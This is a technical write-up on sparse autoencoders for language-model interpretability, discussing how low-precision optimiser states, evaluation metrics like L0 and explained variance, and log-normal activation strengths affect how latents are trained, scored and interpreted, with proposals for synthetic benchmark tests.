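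Stochastic rounding rounds a number up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. Suppose, as a simplification, that an 8-bit grid has 255 equal steps between zero and the largest value in a block of numbers, and that one entry of $v$ is half that value. With no new gradient, the entry should fall by 0.1% per training step, or about an eighth of a grid step. Ordinary rounding returns it to its old value every time, so it can't shrink while the largest value stays the same. Stochastic rounding lowers it by one grid step about 13% of the time, which gives the right average rate. Real optimisers may space their grids differently, but updates much smaller than the spacing have the same problem.

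The damage appeared only on long vectors. On a held-out group of tokens with shorter vectors than usual, all eleven settings gave between 0.94 and 1.24 times the full-precision error. But damage didn't always increase with length. Relative to ordinary tokens, sequence-start vectors are longer in Qwen than in Gemma, yet 8-bit averages raised the error on them less in Qwen, by a factor of 5.59.

The autoencoder never trained on the long vectors, so they can't have distorted its training. A more likely explanation is that rounding left small errors in the weights, which a long input then magnified. Full-precision autoencoders also had larger errors on these tokens than on ordinary ones, by a factor of 2.77 with 32,768 latents and 17.34 with 131,072.

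Using 8-bit averages had little effect on standard test scores. Sparse-probing scores, measured as area under the ROC curve (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) over 113 tasks, fell by 0.0027 in Gemma and 0.0015 in Qwen. These drops were smaller than the variation between runs that differed only in their random seed, which was 0.0056 and 0.0040. Only 4-bit averages caused a clear drop in both models. A test of whether latents could change specific facts in Gemma's output also found no reliable difference between full precision and 8-bit averages.

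With JumpReLU, low precision changed the sparsity itself. Using Anthropic's form of the method and the same sparsity coefficient throughout, chanind-goodfire obtained these results:

| Precision of Adam's averages | Active latents per token |
|---|---|
| Full precision | 17.32 |
| 8-bit | 69.76 |
| 8-bit, stochastic rounding | 86.29 |

Even the full-precision run missed the target of 100 by a wide margin. Nothing in the training loss indicated that the three runs would reach different levels of sparsity.

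The post attributes the difference to the thresholds. In full precision, they moved by a mean of 1.041 times the learning rate per step, compared with 0.0783 times with 8-bit averages. Thresholds that rise 13 times more slowly would leave too many latents active. In a shorter set of runs, L0 was 19.59 in full precision and 331.28 with 8-bit averages. When only the thresholds kept full-precision averages, L0 was 27.13.

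The evidence for this mechanism comes from one seed and a reduced training budget, and chanind-goodfire doesn't treat the numbers as settled. The mechanism also doesn't easily explain the stochastic rounding result. If ordinary rounding simply discards small updates, stochastic rounding should have brought L0 closer to 17.32, but it moved L0 further away. The post doesn't report how widely the activations or thresholds varied, so the failure is consistent with either a wide or a narrow range of activations.

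## What do the usual evaluation scores miss?

Sparse-probing scores barely changed even though 8-bit averages caused large errors on start tokens. Other common scores have similar gaps, which grow when activation sizes vary widely. L0 counts every non-zero activation equally, while explained variance depends on squared error and so mostly reflects the largest activations.

### L0 and explained variance

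Explained variance compares the squared error with the variance of the activity vectors around their average $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}.$$

A perfect autoencoder has a value of 1, and one that always outputs the average vector has a value of 0.

Two autoencoders can match on both L0 and explained variance but differ on most activations. Suppose features are rare, point at right angles to one another, and have log-normal strengths with a median of 1. Autoencoder A reproduces the stronger half of all activations exactly and adds no false ones. Autoencoder B reproduces only the strongest fifth and adds 30 false activations of strength 1 for every 20 correct ones.

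| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per 100 true activations | 50 | 50 |
| Share of active latents that are correct (precision) | 100% | 40% |
| Share of true activations found (recall) | 50% | 20% |
| Explained variance, $\sigma = 1$ | 97.7% | 83.6% |
| Explained variance, $\sigma = 2$ | 99.997% | 99.91% |

At $\sigma = 1$, explained variance still separates the two. At $\sigma = 2$, their scores differ by less than 0.1 percentage points, although B misses every activation between the 50th and 80th percentiles (strengths from 1 to about 5.4).

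Real autoencoders explain less of the variance. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Each explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token. Under the assumptions above, an autoencoder could reach 65% by reproducing only the strongest 5% of activations at $\sigma = 1$, or the strongest 0.015% at $\sigma = 2$. The Claude autoencoders presumably capture many more activations than that, but the percentage alone doesn't show it.

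A few long vectors can also dominate explained variance. In the earlier Qwen2.5-3B example, an autoencoder that reproduced only the start token's vector, which is nearly the same in every text, would score about 75%.

Gao and colleagues used a count that also depends on size. For a list of numbers, it is the square of the sum of their absolute values, divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of non-zero entries when those entries all have the same absolute value, and is lower when they don't. For many log-normal activations with $\sigma = 1$, it would be about 37% of L0.

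They applied it to the effects of latents by deleting each active latent in turn and recording how the language model's logits (the scores it converts into token probabilities) changed. The count came to 10% to 14% of the number of logits, compared with 60% when they deleted single coordinates of the activity vector. This shows that a latent's effects are concentrated, but the count doesn't distinguish a few effects from many unequal ones. It would be 12% for a latent that changed 12% of the logits equally and left the rest alone, and also for one that changed every logit, with log-normal effect sizes and $\sigma \approx 1.46$.

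For activations, a simple remedy is to report L0 at several cut-offs, such as the number of activations above 0.1, 1 and 10.

### Which examples represent a latent?

Researchers usually interpret a latent by reading the text where it fires most strongly. Templeton and colleagues, for example, show excerpts from each latent's top 20 inputs. If a latent has fired 10,000 times, its top 20 activations are the strongest 0.2%. In a log-normal with $\sigma = 1$, these are all at least 18 times the median, and with $\sigma = 2$ they are at least 316 times the median.

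Dividing the range into bins and reading examples from each bin seems fairer, but the result depends on how the bins are chosen. The table compares three ways of making ten bins for a log-normal with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = 2$.

| Bins | Lowest bin | Share in lowest bin | Highest bin | Share in highest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal width, up to the 99.9th percentile | 0 to 48 | 97% | 435 to 483 | 0.02% |
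| Quantile (equal numbers of activations) | 0 to 0.08 | 10% | 13 and above | 10% |
| Logarithmic (equal ratios), 0.1th to 99.9th percentile | 0.002 to 0.007 | 0.6% | 140 to 483 | 0.6% |

Someone who splits activations into ten equal-width bins and reads ten examples from each reads ten from the lower 97% of activations and 90 from the remaining 3%. Quantile bins fix this, but the highest one contains 99.7% of the sum of squares, so it groups together nearly everything that matters for reconstruction. Logarithmic bins separate those large values, but the outermost bins contain only about six of every 1,000 activations, which is too few for rare latents.

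Another option is to sample tokens with probability proportional to activation. If activations are log-normal, this raises $\mu$ by $\sigma^2$, so the median sampled activation is at the 84th percentile of the original distribution when $\sigma = 1$ and the 98th when $\sigma = 2$. The sample is more varied than a list of top examples, but it still comes mostly from the upper tail.

Automated scoring can lose the small activations too. In a common method, one language model writes a description of a latent, and a model then uses it to predict the latent's activations, often as whole numbers from 0 to 10. If 10 stands for the 99.9th percentile, rounding turns 54% of positive activations into 0 at $\sigma = 1$ and 94% at $\sigma = 2$. A description could then score well while being wrong about most of the tokens on which the latent fires.

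### How specific are weak activations?

A latent is specific if its concept is present whenever it fires. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a latent that responds to Arabic script, which is easy to detect from its characters. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. That share rose from 25% where the latent was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5.

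The 25% figure is low for a detector of Arabic script, but it is about 190 times the script's share of the training data, so even the weakest activations carry information about the script.

To judge how much the false positives matter, Bricken and colleagues plotted a histogram that weights each activation by its strength, and most of the weight fell on Arabic text. The histogram is a reasonable summary of what the latent contributes, but it shows little about weak activations. At $\sigma = 2$, the weakest half of all activations has only 2.3% of the weight, so Arabic text could have 97% of the weight even if every activation in that half were on other text.

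Most concepts have no such simple test. Templeton and colleagues therefore used Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model, to rate how well a latent's description matched the text at about 1,000 of its activations. They did this for four latents, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. Strong activations all matched the descriptions well, and the match worsened as activations weakened. They chose these latents for their straightforward interpretations, so the result may not hold for typical ones.

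The evidence at the top of the range may also come from only a few examples. If the 1,000 activations were a random sample from a log-normal with $\sigma = 1$, only about six would exceed half the maximum.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons for the decline. Weak activations might mean that the language model is less confident that the concept is present, or that the text is about something related, as when the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. The description of the latent might be slightly wrong, which would show most at low activations. Interference or a poorly trained autoencoder could also be responsible.

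One informal experiment suggests that the encoder contributes to the lower tail. Researchers kept a trained SAE's decoder, replaced its encoder with a search algorithm, and compared the two sets of activations for one arbitrarily chosen latent. The activations agreed closely where the latent was strongly present but were barely correlated where it was weak, as one would expect if much of the lower tail came from the encoder. However, the search algorithm tends to give any latent it selects a fairly large activation, so its results would differ from the encoder's weak activations even if those were real.

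### How reliably does a latent fire?

Specificity doesn't show a latent's sensitivity, or how reliably it fires when its concept is present. Bricken and colleagues found that their Arabic latent failed to fire on the prefix "al-" in five random examples, and that another Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Templeton and colleagues had difficulty measuring sensitivity at scale because it is hard to produce text about a concept without bias.

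In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short excerpts that activated each latent: the ten with the strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to activation. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts like them, without seeing any description of the latent. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires.

In a test of 2,061 latents from a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about a million latents, most had high sensitivity. Of the 1,347 that also scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. With only ten texts per latent, chance may explain some of the 82, since a latent with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or less about 3% of the time. The probability that it would score 0.2 or less is under 1 in 10,000, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23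 very low scores.

The low scores don't seem to come from badly written text either. Human raters, who didn't know where each text came from, read generated texts that had failed to activate a latent and judged 79% of them indistinguishable from the latent's real examples. They gave the same rating to 83% of real examples.

Average sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider. But the tests excluded latents with too few examples in two million tokens and latents that often failed to fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These rules removed 51% of latents from Gemma Scope autoencoders with 65,000 latents and 79% from those with a million, so the comparison covers a different selection of latents at each width.

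A wide range of activation sizes affects the test in two ways. The new texts imitate examples from the upper tail, so a high score means the latent responds reliably to text like its strongest examples, but it may respond much less reliably to milder cases. The test also counts any positive activation as a success, so a latent whose examples have activations around 100 gets a perfect score even if its activations on the new texts are only 0.1. Reporting where each new activation falls among the latent's usual values would distinguish weak responses from strong ones.

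### Do small activations matter to the language model?

Templeton and colleagues report that rounding small activations to zero can make latents more specific without substantially increasing reconstruction error. If activations are log-normal, rounding would hardly increase the error even if every small activation were correct, so this result doesn't show that the small activations are noise. A better test is to set them to zero and measure how well the language model predicts the next token.

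The informal study that tried a square-root penalty, *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, includes such a test. It used L1 autoencoders trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped and compared four ways of choosing which activations to delete:

- the weakest few on each token
- those below a fixed percentage of their latent's maximum
- those in the lowest percentiles of their latent's activations
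- those below one threshold shared by all latents, such as 0.1

The shared threshold worked best, even though some latents' average activations were about ten times those of others. This fits the earlier result that isolated latents should all have the same threshold.

Deleting half of all activations with the shared threshold increased the squared error and raised the next-token loss by about 0.08 nats, which makes perplexity about 8% higher. If only the squared error had risen, the small activations might have been describing noise that doesn't affect the language model's predictions. The post concludes that they matter for both reconstruction and next-token prediction.

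The original experiment had an unusually high next-token loss, about 5.0 instead of the normal 3.5, because most of the text started in the middle of a document. Repeating most of the tests on the Pile, the autoencoders' training data, lowered the loss and gave similar results except at low L0. The repeat did not include the comparison of the four methods. The experiment also didn't test deleting a random half of the activations, so it doesn't show how much less a small activation matters than a typical one.

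Deleting small activations can increase the squared error by more than the sum of their squares. Suppose the L1 penalty has shrunk a feature of strength 0.2 to an activation of 0.1. Deleting that activation raises the squared error from 0.01 to 0.04, an increase of three times the activation's square. Overlap between decoder vectors adds to this effect. If 50 deleted activations have equal strength and their decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.14 with one another, the total vector removed has a squared length nearly eight times the sum of the activations' squares.

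Loss recovered, a common summary score, would make the deletion look harmless. Deleting the whole activity vector raises the model's loss, and the score is the share of that increase avoided by using the reconstruction instead. For one GPT-2 XL autoencoder, the loss was 2.88 with the original vectors, 3.06 with the reconstructions and above 10 with the vectors deleted, so loss recovered was about 97.5%. A further rise of 0.08 in the loss would lower the score by only about one percentage point.

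The loss can also depend on a large value that carries little information about the text. Delisle and Tan replaced the activation vector's coefficient along its dominant direction with either its overall average or its average at each position in the text.

| Next-token loss (nats) | Original | Same average everywhere | Average at each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 |
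| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 |

In Llama, the position averages restored all 2.01 nats. An autoencoder could therefore improve this score a lot by reproducing a value that position alone predicts. In Qwen, the averages restored only about two thirds of the loss, so the coefficient also depends on something besides position.

One argument for why small activations matter less starts from the output layer. If a latent's direct effect raises token A's logit by $w$ more than token B's for each unit of activation, then an activation of $a$ changes the ratio of their probabilities to

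$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = r_0\,e^{wa},$$

where $r_0$ is the ratio without the latent. If an activation of 1 makes A three times as likely relative to B, an activation of 5 makes it $3^5 = 243$ times as likely. The effect on this ratio grows exponentially.

The effect of a small activation, however, is roughly proportional to its size, not exponentially small. When $wa$ is small, $e^{wa}$ is close to $1 + wa$, so an activation of 0.01 has about a tenth of the effect of an activation of 0.1. The effect on the loss also levels off at large activations if the latent makes the correct token more likely. In the table, A and B are assumed to be the only possible tokens and to start out equally likely.

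| Activation | $P(A)/P(B)$ | Loss if A is correct | Loss if B is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.640 | 0.750 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.288 | 1.386 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.004 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 0.00002 | 10.99 |

When A is correct, raising the activation from 0 to 1 lowers the loss by 0.41, while raising it from 5 to 10 lowers it by only 0.004. Under squared error, the second change would count 25 times as much. When B is correct, the loss keeps growing with the activation, so large activations matter most when they favor the wrong answer.

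Averaging the probability ratio is also risky. If activations were exactly log-normal, the average of $e^{wa}$ would be infinite for any positive $w$. The average of the ratio's logarithm would be finite, so it is safer to report.

This describes only the direct path to the output, so it applies best to latents near the final layer. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model, where a latent's effect on the logits is linear apart from normalisation, so they could make a strong case that larger activations have larger effects. They say the case for deeper models rests on conjecture and heuristic arguments.

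### What do tests on artificial data assume?

Artificial data let researchers check each activation against the truth. *SynthSAEBench* combines 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions and recommends training autoencoders with 4,096 latents. Besides explained variance, it reports the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and F1. MCC is the average cosine between each decoder vector and its matching true direction. F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

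Autoencoders rank differently on different scores in this benchmark, even though its features vary little in strength. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which select latents one at a time to fit the remaining error, had the best explained variance but poor MCC and F1. Matryoshka autoencoders, which train each of several nested groups of latents to reconstruct the input by itself, had the best MCC and F1 but poor explained variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were close to each other on all three scores.

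Each feature's average strength is between 4 and 5, and its standard deviation is typically about 0.6, so a feature on its own has a log-spread of less than 0.2. Many features also belong to hierarchies in which a child's strength is multiplied by its parent's relative strength. Repeated multiplication of this kind can produce a log-normal, but the hierarchies have at most four levels. Even if the effect carries down through all of them, the log-spread at the bottom is only about 0.3.

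A narrow range of feature strengths also makes it easier to predict which features an autoencoder will learn. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which trained 35 autoencoders on this data to test the benchmarks, assumes that 4,096 latents learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. If strengths varied widely, some rarer but stronger features would replace more frequent ones, because learning a feature that is half as frequent as another but 1.5 times as strong removes more squared error.

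*SynthSAEBench* includes a test with more variable activation strengths. It gave every feature the same standard deviation and raised it from 0.5 to 10, with L0 held at 25. F1 and explained variance fell for every type of autoencoder, while MCC rose. The paper attributes the fall in F1 to weak activations that are hard to tell from interference. L1 autoencoders had the best MCC when strengths varied most, a result the paper has no explanation for.

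Two details of the set-up may have contributed. With a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the benchmark's rectified Gaussian gives about 31% of a feature's firings a strength of zero, so those firings leave no trace in the data. The paper defines a feature as firing whenever the random draw switches it on, even at zero strength. If the code follows that definition, recall can't exceed 69% and F1 can't exceed 0.82, however good the autoencoder is.

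The zeros also lowered the true L0 from 34 to about 23 or less, while the autoencoders' L0 stayed at 25. The autoencoders therefore went from having too few active latents to having slightly too many, and *Sparse but Wrong* found that too few does more harm than too many. This change could account for part of the improvement in MCC.

The test also does not approximate a log-normal for features without a parent. At a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 10, the 99th percentile of their positive strengths is only about 3.3 times the median, compared with 10 times for a log-normal with $\sigma = 1$. The strengths of features deep in a hierarchy are products of several such values and have longer upper tails, so the test mixes distributions of different shapes.

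Other artificial tests leave out small activations. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* adds 0.5 to the absolute value of a normal variable, so the 99th percentile is only six times the 1st. The log-normal strengths in the tests by Korznikov and colleagues and in *Beyond SAEs* also cover a narrow range. No published test appears to compare types of autoencoder on log-normal strengths with $\sigma$ of 1 or more.

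*SynthSAEBench* could run one with little new code, because it lets users transform the strengths after drawing them. One would draw each strength $c$ from a normal distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, which is practically never negative, and convert every non-zero value to

$$a = \exp\!\big(-\sigma^2 + \sigma\,(c-10)\big).$$

This gives a log-normal distribution with a mean square of 1 for every $\sigma$. Each feature's importance then stays the same as $\sigma$ increases, so a change in the scores can't come from some features becoming stronger. Parent scaling should be off because it would add more spread.

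The values of $\sigma$ might range from 0.25 to 2. A second set of runs would vary magnitudes between features instead of within them. A third would replace the log-normals with gamma distributions of the same mean and variance. If the scores were the same for both distributions, they would depend on the variance rather than the log-normal shape.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* has controls that would be useful here, including an ideal autoencoder with the true directions and activations, one with random weights and a realistic L0, and one with a shuffled decoder. The comparison should report recall and squared error separately for each tenth of the true strengths, which would expose autoencoders like B in the first example. With five types of autoencoder, six values of $\sigma$ and five random seeds, the basic comparison needs 150 training runs, or about 38 to 50 hours on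 one H100 GPU at the benchmark's stated 15 to 20 minutes per run.
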